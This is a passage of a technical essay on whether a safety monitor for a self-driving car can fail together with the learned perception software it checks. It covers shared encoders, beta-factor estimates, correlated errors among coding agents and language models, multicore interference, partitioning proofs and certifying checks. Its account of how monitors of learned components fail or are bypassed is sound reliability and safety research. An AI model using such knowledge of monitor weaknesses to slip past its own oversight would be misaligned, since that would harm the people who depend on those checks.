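Theorem 2 still holds, because it covers only cases in which B is correct. But the shared encoder changes how often B is correct when M is wrong. If B fails in 1 situation out of 1,000, independently of M, the lane boundaries are right in 999 out of 1,000 situations in which M is wrong. By the figures above, they are right in only half of the situations in which E has corrupted M.

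### One encoder for lanes and obstacles

Bansal and colleagues write that lane detection is independent of obstacle detection in TransFuser++, the network they tested. This is correct by their definition, since neither output feeds the other. But the network's lane map and vehicle boxes come from one encoder, as in the example.

In the original *TransFuser*, the lane and vehicle decoders both read the lidar branch of the encoder, after it has exchanged information with the camera branch. Jaeger and colleagues describe a map in TransFuser++ that assigns each point to one of 11 classes, including vehicles, pedestrians and two kinds of lane marking. If a monitor took both the lanes and M's obstacles from this map, they would share a decoder as well as the encoder, and labelling a vehicle as a lane marking would cause both a lane error and a missed obstacle.

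The sharing is deliberate. Jaeger and colleagues first trained the encoder on the perception tasks alone, then continued with all the tasks together. This raised the driving score, which combines the share of the route completed with penalties for infractions, from 50 to 54. When they froze the encoder after the first stage, the score fell to 44. Sharing one encoder across all tasks seems to improve driving, which gives designers a reason to build in the common ancestor.

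The same holds for the later version that Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues trained for a harder set of CARLA routes (*Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*, 2024). They changed the architecture very little and kept the joint perception tasks. They also describe a failure that suggests another common ancestor. After passing a construction site in the opposite lane, the car often failed to return to its own lane once the traffic cones had left the camera image, although the lidar still registered them. Zimmerlin and colleagues suspect the network relies too heavily on the camera.

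The camera is upstream of both B and M in this network. It is not upstream of a monitor that reads only lidar, but it is upstream of S if S reads the lane map. Low sun can wash out a picture while the camera works as specified, so assuming that sensors do not malfunction may not rule out this case.

We can't tell from the architecture whether faults in this encoder often reach both outputs. In the night-time scene described earlier, the lane map was accurate while the planned path was badly wrong, so outputs that share features can go wrong separately. The driving experiments of Bansal and colleagues don't help here, because they replayed old driving commands and so bypassed the encoder. A researcher could test this directly by corrupting the encoder's features during recorded drives and counting how often the lane output, the vehicle output, or both go wrong. A designer could also give lane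 detection its own network, which would remove E as a common ancestor, though the two networks might still share a camera and training data.

### The beta-factor model

Reliability engineers often estimate the effect of shared causes with a single number, β, the fraction of a component's failures that strike its partner at the same time. If each of two components fails with probability p, both fail together with probability

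βp + [(1 − β)p]².

The term βp covers the shared failures, and the square covers the coincidence of two separate ones.

In the earlier case, each detector fails in 1 situation out of 1,000 and a tenth of the failures are shared, so β is 0.1. The joint probability is then 0.0001 + 0.00000081, or about 1 in 10,000. This is a hundred times the joint probability for independent failures, which is one in a million. Even with a β of 0.001, the joint probability is double that for independent failures.

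As components become more reliable, shared causes account for a larger share of their joint failures. If engineers make both components ten times more reliable and there are no shared causes, the probability that both fail falls by a factor of a hundred. If a tenth of each component's failures come from shared causes (β = 0.1), it falls by a factor of only about ten, because nearly all the joint failures are shared ones. Beyond a certain point, separating the components would do more good than improving them further.

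β is hard to know in advance. The graph helps by listing the common ancestors, but it gives no figure for how often each one fails, and some shared causes are not components at all. Morikawa and Matsubara (2020), in *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components*, ask engineers to analyse both cascading and common-cause failures between a learned component and its monitor, and to remove the fundamental causes. They also propose a design with three or more redundant learned components, each with a different model, different training data and a different development team. They suggest that simultaneous wrong outputs from all of them might count as a "safe fault", which needs no further protection, provided the components work independently. Several experiments have tested whether separate development gives that kind of independence.

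### Programs written separately

In N-version programming, several teams each write a program from the same specification, and the system runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the idea in 1986. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) describes Knight and Leveson's experiment and repeats it with AI systems.

Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities write the same program without communicating. The program takes a set of radar points, checks 15 mostly geometric conditions and decides whether to authorise a missile launch. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before it ran on a million random inputs. A version failed on an input if any of its 241 output bits differed from those of a reference program. Two or more versions failed on the same input more often than their individual failure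 rates would predict if failures were independent, and chance could not plausibly explain the difference. The same team later found that a few types of mistake, mainly in geometric calculations, caused most of the coincident failures.

The dependency graph has no arrow from one student's program to another's, but the students shared a specification, had similar training, and worked on the same problem, some parts of which were harder than others.

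Varying difficulty is enough to link failures, even if no version copies another and no shared component breaks. Suppose 99 per cent of inputs are so easy that no version fails on them, and on the remaining 1 per cent each version fails with probability 0.1, independently of the others. Each version then fails on 1 input in 1,000 overall. Two versions both fail on 1 per cent of the harder inputs, or 1 in 10,000 overall, the same rate as a β of 0.1 would give. Night and heavy rain may have this effect on a car, since they can make lanes and obstacles hard to see at the same time.

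Ron and colleagues replaced the students with coding agents, AI systems that write and test programs. They combined five agent systems, 23 underlying models and three programming languages into 69 configurations, using models as recent as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The agents received the original specification, and 48 of their programs passed the 200 tests. On the million inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if they failed independently.

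Many of the faults came from one mistake in geometry. Two of the conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many agents computed the circle that passes through all three points, but for a long, flat triangle that circle is much larger than the smallest one that contains them. Changing the language or the agent often made no difference. There were 146 pairs of programs in different languages where both programs failed at least once, and in 81 of them the two programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

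Ron and colleagues nevertheless conclude that N-version programming with coding agents is useful. They tried all 17,296 possible groups of three programs, with a majority vote in each. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, and 11,844 groups never failed.

Of the 48 programs, 27 never failed, and a group with at least two of them cannot be outvoted. There are 10,296 such groups, and they make up most of the groups that never failed. The worst program failed 10,469 times, which accounts for 218 of the average of 387 failures per program. Voting handles that kind of failure very well, because the other two members outvote the bad one. It does little about the shared mistake. The worst groups still failed 419 times, which is also the number of coincident failures within each of the three languages.

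### Errors that learned models share

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues measured the same effect across many tasks in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026). Twelve language models wrote solutions to 224 programming problems in five languages, under three styles of prompt. For each pair of solutions, the researchers compared the number of tests both failed with the number expected by chance. If one solution fails 5 of 10 tests and another fails 4, for example, the expected overlap is 2. On average, 65.9 per cent of pairs overlapped significantly more than expected by chance. On unusual inputs, such as the largest size the problem allows, the share rose to 71.8 per cent.

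In the same study, a vote among three solutions achieved 43 per cent of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and a vote among five achieved 44 per cent. When all the solutions came from one model, the figures dropped to 27 and 24 per cent. Changing the prompt had almost no effect. This suggests that the choice of model matters far more than the prompt for making components diverse.

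Different models can also give the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent if they had guessed randomly among the wrong options. On the other, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Models from the same company or with the same base architecture agreed more often, but more accurate models also had more similar errors, even when they shared neither.

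This doesn't necessarily contradict Nogueira and colleagues, whose stronger models had more distinctive failures than the weaker ones, because the two studies measured different things. Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both models got wrong and checked whether the answers matched. Nogueira and colleagues checked whether two programs failed the same tests, even if their wrong outputs differed. A tempting wrong option raises agreement in multiple-choice tests, and so does a mistake in the answer key, because two good models will then both give the right answer and be marked wrong. Neither result is a value of β, which requires knowing how often both fail out of all cases.

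Kim and colleagues also had one model grade the answers of others. The grading model overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. A learned safety monitor could have the same problem, since it would be most likely to approve the mistakes it shares with the component it checks. A geometric monitor therefore has an advantage beyond being easier to verify.

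Voting can do worse than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best model alone was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent, but voting gave no way to identify which model that was.

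Correlated errors also appear in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three models from different companies on 568 questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors, on a scale where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. The paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. Some of the correlation is unavoidable, since a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. The human figures come from earlier research, so the gap between models and humans may also partly reflect different questions.

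All of these measurements are of language models, and most compare models doing the same task. B and M do different tasks on the same scene, so their β could be higher or lower. The results still show that separate companies, codebases and programming languages are weak evidence of independent failure. Two outputs of one network are less separate than any of these pairs.

### Counting joint failures

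Crash reports can support almost any conclusion about whether B and M fail together. Suppose each is wrong in 1 situation out of 1,000, independently of the other, and consider a million situations in each of two cars. One car crashes if either component is wrong, and the other crashes only if both are.

| State of the detectors | Situations | Crashes if either fault is enough | Crashes if both are needed |
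|---|---|---|---|
| both correct | 998,001 | 0 | 0 |
| only B wrong | 999 | 999 | 0 |
| only M wrong | 999 | 999 | 0 |
| both wrong | 1 | 1 | 1 |

An investigator of the first car has 1,999 crash reports, and both detectors were wrong in only one of them, so a fault in M seems to make a fault in B very unlikely. An investigator of the second car finds both detectors wrong in every crash and may conclude that they always fail together. The detectors are independent in both cars. Both patterns appear because the investigators look only at crashes, which statisticians call selection bias.

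The crash is downstream of both detectors in the graph. Looking only at cases with a particular downstream result can make unrelated causes of that result look related, or hide a real relation between them. Reports of emergency braking or near misses have the same problem, because the behaviour of B and M affects which situations get reported.

Engineers therefore need a sample chosen without regard to the outcome, including drives on which nothing happened. They can run both detectors on labelled recordings and count the situations in which B is wrong, M is wrong, or both are. If each detector is wrong 1 time in 1,000, 100,000 separate situations should contain about 0.1 joint failures when the detectors are independent and about 10 when β is 0.1. This difference is large enough to tell the two cases apart. Consecutive frames of the same scene do not count as separate situations.

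## Which connections does a data-flow diagram leave out?

Replaying recorded drives can show how often two components are wrong together, but it misses some of the ways one can affect the other. The recorded car keeps the speed it had during the drive, whatever the software now commands, so the replay leaves out effects that the software would have by changing the car's speed. A replay can also run on a powerful office computer, where the learned software and the safety monitor hardly compete for memory or processor time, although that competition matters in a moving car.

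A data-flow diagram has an arrow wherever one component sends data to another. Most software projects already have one, so it is a natural starting point for a dependency graph. But it omits faults that travel through hardware two components share, the motion of the car, or choices engineers made while building the components.

### Two programs on one chip

Suppose the learned obstacle detector M and the monitor S run on the same chip and share a connection to memory. When M moves large amounts of data over that connection, S waits longer for its lidar points. M sends S no data, and S still computes the right answer, but the answer comes late. For the property "S reports in time", the graph must include the path M → memory connection → S.

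Designers have good reasons to share a chip this way. Bansal and colleagues report that Depth Clustering, the geometric algorithm in S, can process a scan of 169,600 points in 40 milliseconds on a single core of an embedded NVIDIA computer. That leaves the other cores and the graphics processor for neural networks. Perception Simplex does not analyse the consequences of sharing the chip. It assumes that all communication is on time and lossless, and leaves timing to earlier work.

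Aircraft designers faced the same question decades ago. *Partitioning in Avionics Architectures* (Rushby, 1999) describes how the autopilot, the flight management system and other functions traditionally each had their own computers, with as many as 50 processors among the major functions of a large airliner. Faults mostly stayed where they began because the functions shared little. Running several functions on one computer system saves weight, power and maintenance, but a faulty function might monopolise the processor, overwrite another function's memory or send commands to its actuators.

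The remedy is partitioning, which reserves a protected share of the computer for each function. Rushby's benchmark is an imaginary system in which every partition has its own processor and devices, and dedicated lines carry all messages between partitions. A real partitioned system should contain faults equally well.

Partitioning in space prevents software in one partition from changing another partition's code or private data, or commanding its private devices. Usually a memory management unit enforces this in hardware by checking every memory access against a table of permitted addresses. Rushby mentions two spacecraft that were lost because they lacked such protection. On Phobos I, a keyboard buffer overflowed into the memory of a critical flight-control function. On Clementine, a software fault sent garbage over an unprotected bus, and a device interpreted it as a command to fire all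 the thrusters without limit.

Partitioning in time means that software in one partition cannot affect the service that another gets from shared resources, including how soon it gets access and for how long. The operating system's kernel can give each partition a fixed slot, such as 20 milliseconds in every 100, and take the processor back when the slot ends. That isn't always enough, because the interrupted program may still hold a device that others need.

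Fixed slots also make the delay predictable, but it can still be long. If S needs 40 milliseconds of processor time and gets 20 in every 100, it finishes 120 milliseconds after its first slot begins. If a scan arrives just after a slot begins and has to wait for the next one, S finishes about 220 milliseconds after the scan arrives.

### When several cores run at once

On a chip with several cores, M can run on one core during S's slot on another. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's *AMC 20-193 Use of multi-core processors* (2022) addresses this, and the US counterpart is the FAA's *Use of Multi-Core Processors* (2024). AMC 20-193 defines an interference channel as a property of the platform that may cause interference between programs or tasks. It warns that such coupling exists even when no data or control passes explicitly between them.

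The channels it lists include shared memory, caches (small, fast stores of recently used data), peripherals and the interconnect, the network that joins the cores to everything else. The interconnect can cause delays, make data inconsistent or reorder transactions, so S might give a wrong answer as well as a late one.

Two programs can interfere with each other even if they use different resources. Wind River's *Mitigation of interference in Multicore Processors* (2024) shows a chip whose interconnect is a ring. One core's requests to resource A occupy part of the ring, so a second core's requests to resource D have to take another route. An engineer who compared the memory and devices each program uses would find no overlap.

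Learned detectors often run on graphics processors, and EASA exempts some of these from its multicore objectives. The exemption covers a graphics processor that works under the control of another core and connects to it only through a conventional databus, but not one that shares memory, a cache or the interconnect with the other cores. Embedded chips often have a single main memory for the graphics processor and the other cores, so a graphics processor running a detector on such a chip would not be exempt.

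In *Denial-of-Service Attacks on Shared Cache in Multicore* (2019), Michael Bechtel and Heechul Yun wrote programs designed to overload a shared cache and ran them beside a victim task on a popular embedded platform. The victim had a core to itself, yet it took more than 300 times as long as it did alone. Dividing the cache between the programs did not prevent the slowdown, because they still shared a small buffer that holds data on its way from the cache back to memory.

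In the Perception Simplex tests, the two parts of S together took 7.7 milliseconds on average. If S took 300 times as long, it would need 2.3 seconds, and a car moving at 17.71 metres per second would travel 41 metres in that time.

An ordinary neural network might not load the memory in such a damaging way. Mistaking a trailer for sky doesn't by itself change how much memory M uses. But a crowded scene may give M more objects to process, and a bug in the surrounding software could produce almost any load. Sha's definition of safe use requires S to survive all of M's faults, so testing S under M's normal load is not enough.

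Software can limit the interference. Jean, Mutuel and Soulat (2020), in *Assurance of Multicore Processors*, list methods that divide a cache or the banks of main memory between programs. They also list Memguard, a regulator that uses hardware counters to limit each core's memory accesses. Each method controls a particular resource, so engineers need to know which resource causes the delay.

### What proofs of isolation cover

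*A Formal Model of Partitioning for Integrated Modular Avionics* adapts noninterference from computer security to applications that share an avionics computer, and applies the result to three candidate designs. The proof is about a model, so someone still has to show that the finished computer matches it.

The developers of seL4, a small operating-system kernel, narrowed that gap. They proved, with a computer checking each step, that the kernel's C code follows its specification. Further proofs show that, in a suitable configuration, a program can change only the memory it has permission to change. These proofs also rule out information leaks through the memory and services that the kernel controls. They would be strong evidence that M and S are partitioned in space.

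The seL4 proofs assume that the hardware behaves as specified and that no device bypasses the memory protection. They don't cover timing channels. A correctly configured seL4 system could stop M from changing any of S's data, but M could still delay S through the cache or the memory connection. The proofs justify removing the data arrow from M to S, but removing the arrow from the graph for "S reports in time" would need separate evidence.

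### From the driving command back to the monitor

Even if S has its own computer, M affects what S has to deal with. M influences the driving command A, and through it the next lidar scan. The route shows up once we unroll the graph into numbered copies of each component, one for each cycle. With V for the vehicle's motion, one path is

M1 → A1 → V2 → L2 → S2.

Forbidding every path from M to S in this unrolled graph would rule out every monitor in a moving car. It is more useful to ask whether S can still do its job for any motion that the learned software may command. In his earlier survey, Rushby counts the environment among the sources of faults that a dependable system must tolerate, and here the learned software creates part of that environment.

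The clearest example is speed. S is certain to detect an obstacle of a given height only within a certain range. Subtracting a safety margin leaves a distance D in which the car has to stop. At speed v, the car travels vL during the delay L before the brakes act, and then v²/(2a) while braking at a constant deceleration a. It stops in time if

vL + v²/(2a) ≤ D.

Solving for v gives the highest safe speed:

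√((aL)² + 2aD) − aL.

In the Perception Simplex simulations, a is 7.5 metres per second squared and L is 0.01 seconds. Bansal and colleagues calculate a limit of 17.71 metres per second for an obstacle 0.75 metres high, which implies a stopping distance of about 21.1 metres. Their simulated lidar reaches 100 metres, but the detection guarantee for an obstacle of this height covers a much shorter distance.

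Now suppose the learned driver chooses 20 metres per second, only 13 per cent above the limit. The car covers 0.2 metres before the brakes act and has 20.9 metres left. Braking takes 2a off the square of the speed for every metre travelled, so the square falls from 400 to about 87, and the car is still moving at 9.3 metres per second at the point where it should have stopped. The excess speed causes the collision, even though S detected the obstacle as guaranteed and all the data it received were correct.

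### A late monitor needs a slower car

The shared chip can affect this calculation through the delay L. In the table, D stays at 21.1 metres and only L changes. The last column shows how fast a car that started at 17.71 metres per second would still be moving after travelling that distance.

| Delay before braking | Highest safe speed | Speed left after 21.1 m |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 s | 17.71 m/s | 0 |
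| 0.048 s | 17.43 m/s | 3.2 m/s |
| 0.22 s | 16.21 m/s | 7.5 m/s |
| 1 s | 11.80 m/s | 16.2 m/s |

The second row comes from the paper's measurements. The monitor took up to 38.4 milliseconds to detect obstacles and up to 9.8 to handle faults, a total of 48.2 milliseconds, which is nearly five times the 10 used to calculate the limit. The two worst cases may never coincide, but these figures also exclude time spent waiting for input. The correction to the limit is small, about 0.3 metres per second.

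The simulations could hardly have revealed this difference because the initial speeds rose in steps of 5 metres per second, so the fastest speed below the limit was 15 metres per second. At that speed, the car needs about 15.7 metres to stop even with the longer delay. The third row of the table uses the 220-millisecond delay from the fixed-time-slot example and shows that even a well-partitioned chip needs its own speed limit.

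### Closing the route through speed

In the design of Perception Simplex, S limits the car's speed as well as applying the emergency brake. The learned driver still chooses the speed, but S can stop the car from any speed up to the limit. The path from A to S remains in the unrolled graph, but it no longer carries the fault "too fast to stop". In the simulations, however, the researchers did not enforce the limit. They used it only to identify the runs in which they expected the guarantee to hold.

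A fixed speed limit would not be enough on real roads, because fog shortens the lidar's range and a wet road lengthens the braking distance. If the available deceleration falls from 7.5 to 4 metres per second squared, the limit falls to 12.9 metres per second. A car that enters the wet stretch at 17.71 metres per second needs about 1.2 seconds to slow to the new limit, and until then the guarantee doesn't hold. S would have to lower the limit before conditions change, or drivers would have to accept a lower limit everywhere. S also needs a speed measurement that M cannot corrupt, for instance from wheel sensors.

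Control engineers use invariant sets as a more general description of the states from which a system can still recover. A set of states is invariant under a controller if the system, once in the set, stays there while that controller runs. If the set is invariant under the simple controller and contains only safe states, the simple controller can take over from any of them. *RSimplex* (Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, 2018) switches to the simple controller when the system is about to leave such a set.

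For a braking car with negligible delay, the set contains the states where v² ≤ 2ad. Here v is the car's speed, a is its braking deceleration, and d is the distance to the nearest point where S cannot rule out an obstacle. Each metre of braking lowers both v² and 2ad by 2a, so if the inequality holds when the brakes go on, it holds until the car stops. If the delay is not negligible, S has to brake early enough that the car will still be in the set when the brakes act.

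A fixed speed limit is a crude version of this test because it assumes that S may discover an obstacle at the end of its guaranteed range at any moment. The invariant set also covers closer obstacles, which require a lower speed.

The set is valid only while the physical model is accurate. Wang and colleagues use the example of an inverted pendulum, a rod that a moving cart keeps upright. Damage to the cart's wheels increases friction, so the simple controller may no longer be able to recover from states that were safe before. RSimplex therefore includes a second monitor that estimates how far the machine's behaviour departs from the model, and switches to the simple controller when the estimate exceeds a threshold. This monitor reads the complex controller's commands, but its estimate remains valid even if the commands are wrong. The design still assumes working sensors and actuators, and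 a minimum time between physical failures.

Steering is another physical route besides speed. A sharp turn by the learned driver might put the car on course for an obstacle that is already too close for the lidar guarantee to cover. Limiting speed shortens the stopping distance but does not make S detect the obstacle. A designer could also limit how sharply the car may turn towards space that S has not recently checked.

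### Connections made in the office

Engineers can create a path from M to S before either program runs. Suppose they want to reduce false alarms from S. In recorded drives, S reports 10,000 obstacles, and 200 of them are missing from M's list. The engineers assume that M is right and adjust S's noise filter until it removes 190 of the 200. If 20 of the 200 were real obstacles that M had missed, and the filter removes real and false ones in equal proportion, it removes about 19 of the 20 obstacles that the car needed S to detect.

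Running S on a separate computer would not help, because M's mistakes are already built into S's settings. The no-path proof does not rule this out, because it treats S's rule for computing its output as fixed, and here M's earlier behaviour changed that rule. Engineers can avoid the problem by comparing S's output with obstacles that people have labelled, as Bansal and colleagues did in their test on recorded drives.

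Shared configuration also creates a common cause. M and S may both read the lidar's height above the road from one file, and the analysis of what S is certain to detect depends on that height. If a workshop refits the lidar 10 centimetres lower and nobody updates the file, both programs use the wrong height. A data-flow diagram rarely includes a settings file, let alone the technician who edits it.

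Updates can also change what a message means without changing its format. Suppose M's list has always contained only obstacles that M rated as more than 50% likely to be real. A new version adds less certain ones, each with a confidence score, and the planner ignores those with low scores. S is unchanged and still reads only the positions, and every program still reads the list without an error. If M gives a stopped car a low score, the planner drives on, while S finds the car on M's list and does not brake.

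An update can affect S even if it changes no messages. A larger neural network may generate more memory traffic and slow S down if they share a chip. Jean and colleagues point out that operators may add new software to a platform throughout its life, so engineers may have to test a wider range of loads than they did originally.

### Looking for missing arrows

For shared hardware, Jean and colleagues start with the chip's technical manuals and list the initiators, which can start an operation, and the targets, which respond. Cores and devices that access memory directly are initiators, and memory is a typical target. A set of initiators with unrestricted access to a set of targets forms an *interference path*. It becomes an *interference channel* only if tests find interference that the equipment cannot tolerate. Testers run a program on one core while other cores put heavy loads on the shared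 hardware, and measure how much longer the program takes.

The result is a penalty that engineers add to the program's longest running time. If S takes at most 48 milliseconds when it runs alone and the penalty is 50 per cent, they should use 72 milliseconds to calculate the speed limit. EASA prefers tests on the actual chip in its final configuration to simulations, because manufacturers often keep the relevant mechanisms secret.

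To find connections that run through the physical world, an analyst can check each condition of S's guarantee to see whether a driving command can change it. For instance, the learned driver could follow a truck through its spray and keep the laser light from returning to the sensor. Each such effect is an arrow from A to a later S, and the designer has to limit the command or narrow the guarantee.

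The same exercise can reveal ordinary data links that a simplified drawing leaves out. In Perception Simplex, S decides whether an obstacle is dangerous by predicting the car's position along the path planned by the driving software. The six-part drawing of the car has no arrow carrying that path to S. If M misses an obstacle and the planned path runs through it, S still classifies the obstacle as dangerous. But if the path goes around an obstacle and a steering fault keeps the car going straight, S may classify the obstacle as safe and not brake.

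To find connections introduced during development, engineers can trace who chose each number in S and which data they used. They can also check what else reads the same settings file, and repeat the tests of S after every change to M. Another test is to have a second team choose S's thresholds without access to M's outputs. If the two versions of S disagree mainly about obstacles that M misses, M probably influenced the first version.

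Another test looks for any direct influence of M on S at run time. Engineers feed S the same recorded lidar data twice on the car's own computer, once with M running normally and once with M replaced by a program that outputs nonsense and uses as much memory as it can. Any unintended difference in S's output or its timing means the diagram is missing an arrow. This test cannot find an influence through the car's motion, because the recording fixes the motion, or through S's thresholds, because they are the same in both runs.

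### Why no search is complete

Jean and colleagues conclude that nobody, including the manufacturer, can test every configuration of a commercial multicore chip. For example, if each of eight cores can run any of just 20 test programs, there are 25.6 billion combinations. Testing each combination for one second would take about 800 years, even without varying when each program starts.

Testers therefore assume that similar loads cause similar delays, and spread their tests across the range. They cannot rule out an isolated combination with a much longer delay. The method that Jean and colleagues describe can only put an upper bound on how much of the range such exceptions might occupy, and this bound depends on the same assumption.

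A proof doesn't remove the difficulty, because it covers only what its model includes. A model of memory permissions contains no write-back buffer, so no theorem about that model can rule out a delay in the buffer. Adding the buffer would cover that route but not others that remain unknown. The development process doesn't even have a fixed list of components to model, since a remark over lunch about M's weak spots might influence how an engineer sets a threshold in S.

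Rushby observes in *Composition of Critical Properties* that in most systems, almost every component can indirectly affect every other. He recommends concentrating on direct interactions and the channels through which they happen, and watching for unintended consequences of the intended ones. The lists of obstacles and lane boundaries are intended channels.

Designers can also reduce the number of places where an unknown connection could exist. EASA requires engineers to deal with any interference channel they discover, however late in the project, and suggests that they consider a safety net independent of the multicore chip. Putting S on its own computer, with its own memory and power supply, removes every route through M's chip, including those nobody has found. The two programs are still connected through the lidar, road and group of engineers they share.

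## Can a check make an existing path harmless?

Separate hardware removes unwanted paths, but some paths have to stay, because a learned driver is useless if none of its output reaches the steering or the brakes. Engineers can stop faults from travelling along these paths by adding a check, as Joe did by having his program test quicksort's result before using it.

A check can make an existing path harmless under two conditions. Every path from the learned component to the safety decision must pass through the check, and the check must be sound, meaning it never accepts an unsafe value. A sound check may still reject some safe values, so the system also needs a safe fallback for rejections.

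In graph theory, a set of nodes is a cut between two components if deleting them leaves no path from one component to the other. This is different from a cut set in a fault tree. To test the first condition, an engineer deletes the check from the drawing and looks for a remaining path. Suppose a check C stands between the obstacle detector M and the driving command A, but M also sends its obstacle list to a cruise control that feeds A. Deleting C leaves the path M → cruise control → A, so that path needs a check too.

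If both conditions hold, a fault in M can change which safe command the car carries out but cannot make the command unsafe. However, the search for remaining paths does not test soundness, because it gives the same result even if C lets everything through.

### Filters in security policies

Security engineers have long written policies that allow information to flow only through an approved component. *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies* (Rushby, 1992) gives the example of a device that encrypts messages before they enter a public network. Messages arrive at the "Red" side in plain text and leave from the "Black" side. The body of each message goes through an encryption unit, while the header goes through a bypass because the network's switches have to read the address. The policy allows information to flow from Red to Black only through these two components.

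Ordinary noninterference cannot express this policy, because Red does affect Black. Rushby builds on a definition by Haigh and Young that takes the order of events into account. An action by Red may affect Black only if the encryption unit or the bypass acts in between. The permitted flows are not transitive, because Red may affect the bypass and the bypass may affect Black, but Red may not affect Black directly.

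This formalises the first condition, that the approved components form a cut. Rushby notes in a footnote that specifying what those components must do is a separate problem. A bypass that copied headers of any length would satisfy the policy even if faulty software on the Red side put the whole secret message in the header. To prevent such a leak, the bypass would have to test each header, for instance by accepting only addresses from a fixed list.

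### Answers that come with a proof

A check is easiest to make sound when the untrusted component supplies evidence along with its answer. Computer scientists call a program that does this a certifying algorithm. Suppose a program claims that 23 is the greatest common divisor of 391 and 299, and offers the numbers −3 and 4 as evidence. A checker confirms that 23 divides both numbers and that

−3 × 391 + 4 × 299 = 23.

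Any number that divides both 391 and 299 also divides the left side of this equation, so it divides 23 and cannot be larger than 23. The claim is correct even if the program guessed it.

Proof-carrying code, which George Necula and Peter Lee developed in the 1990s, extends the idea to whole programs. The supplier attaches a formal proof that the program obeys a rule, such as never writing outside its own memory, and the receiving computer checks the proof before running the program. Checking a proof is mechanical, even though finding one can be very hard. This suits a learned component, since it can search by any method and a mistake leads only to a rejection.

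The method requires a definition of correctness that a program can test. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) propose independent checks on the outputs of large general-purpose models wherever correctness can be specified formally. Nobody has such a definition of a pedestrian in terms of pixels, so M cannot prove that it has listed every pedestrian. It could support a narrower claim, for example by listing the lidar points that lie on the road surface along the planned path. A small program could then look up those points in its own copy of the scan. Finding them there would be evidence that the surface was visible at those points, provided the lidar was working.

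### Accept, ask again, or brake

*Synergistic Simplex* uses this kind of check in the link from the safety monitor S to the learned driver. According to Bansal and colleagues, S handles each proposed action as follows.

1. S tests the action against its safety constraints. If the action passes, the car carries it out.
2. If the action fails, S sends the constraints to the learned driver in a form it can use, such as the position of an obstacle it has missed, and asks for another proposal.
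3. If the new proposal passes, the car carries it out. Otherwise S takes its own safe action, which is to brake.

Perception Simplex is the special case in which the "new proposal" is always to brake.

Theorem 1 states that the action chosen always satisfies the constraints. It assumes that (1) the test is sound, (2) there is a set of states, including the car's starting state, from which S always has a safe action that keeps the car in the set, and (3) S is operating within its design limits. The proof considers the three possible outcomes. If the car carries out either proposal, that proposal passed a sound test. If it carries out the action S chose, that action is safe by assumption 2. The theorem assumes nothing about the learned driver, so it would hold even if the proposals were random.

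The theorem covers one decision at a time, so the choice of constraints matters. In Crenshaw's example of a car heading for a wall, an action can cause no collision while it lasts but still leave the car unable to stop in time. Under the second assumption, S's own action keeps the car in a recoverable state, but the proposals S accepts might not. The constraints therefore have to require that accepted proposals also keep the car in a recoverable state. Al-Eryani (2026), in *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, calls confusing safe states with recoverable ones a common error in applied runtime assurance.

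Asking the planner for another proposal also takes time, which the theorem leaves out. If the planner takes 0.2 seconds to reply, a car travelling at 15 metres per second moves three metres closer to the obstacle. S therefore needs a deadline, and it has to test the new proposal against where the car will be when the action begins.

The lane link can make the test unsound, because S then relies on one learned output while testing another. With that link, Theorem 1 also needs the assumption that the lanes are correct.

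TransFuser++, the learned driver in the main experiments, cannot accept outside constraints. Bansal and colleagues therefore tested the request for a second proposal separately, in the nuPlan simulator, using a planner that accepts them. The planner again missed an obstacle in the car's own lane. The car completed 29 of 39 routes (74 per cent), whereas no car with a monitor completed the corresponding route in the main experiments.

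The comparison is loose because the two tests used different simulators and planners. Bansal and colleagues explain that the nuPlan planner sometimes began a lane change before the car reached the zone in which S would brake, and in those cases the constraints arrived in time to be useful. They report no runs of the same planner with the link switched off, so it is unclear how many of the 29 successes the link caused. Still, the result suggests a way to reduce unnecessary stops without putting any learned information into the safety test.

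### Intact messages with wrong contents

Many checks in a vehicle test only whether a message arrived as its sender sent it. The sender adds its identity, a sequence number, a time stamp and a checksum, which is a short number computed from the whole message. The receiver recomputes the checksum and rejects the message if the result doesn't match. It also detects lost messages from gaps in the sequence and duplicates from repeated numbers. With enough of these measures at both ends, engineers do not have to trust the cables and switches in between. They call this the black-channel principle because it treats the network as a black box.

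Such checks catch almost none of a detector's own mistakes. If M overlooks a trailer, it computes the checksum from a list without the trailer, and the receiver's result matches. Al-Eryani makes the same point about mobile networks, where a phone can deliberately create bad reception, report it truthfully, and pass every cryptographic check.

To test the contents, the receiver has to compare them with something else, such as physical limits, earlier values or another sensor. A precise interface description helps. Zheng and colleagues recommend that it state the units, coordinate system, validity period and uncertainty of each output, and that components be able to return "unknown". S could then reject a list that is two seconds old or gives distances in feet. But a recent list with low stated uncertainty could omit the trailer and still meet the description. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge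 that such specifications are not guarantees by themselves.

### Qantas Flight 72

On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth suddenly pitched nose-down at 37,000 feet. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured, 12 people seriously. *In-flight upset* (2011), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, traces the accident to a content check that almost always worked.

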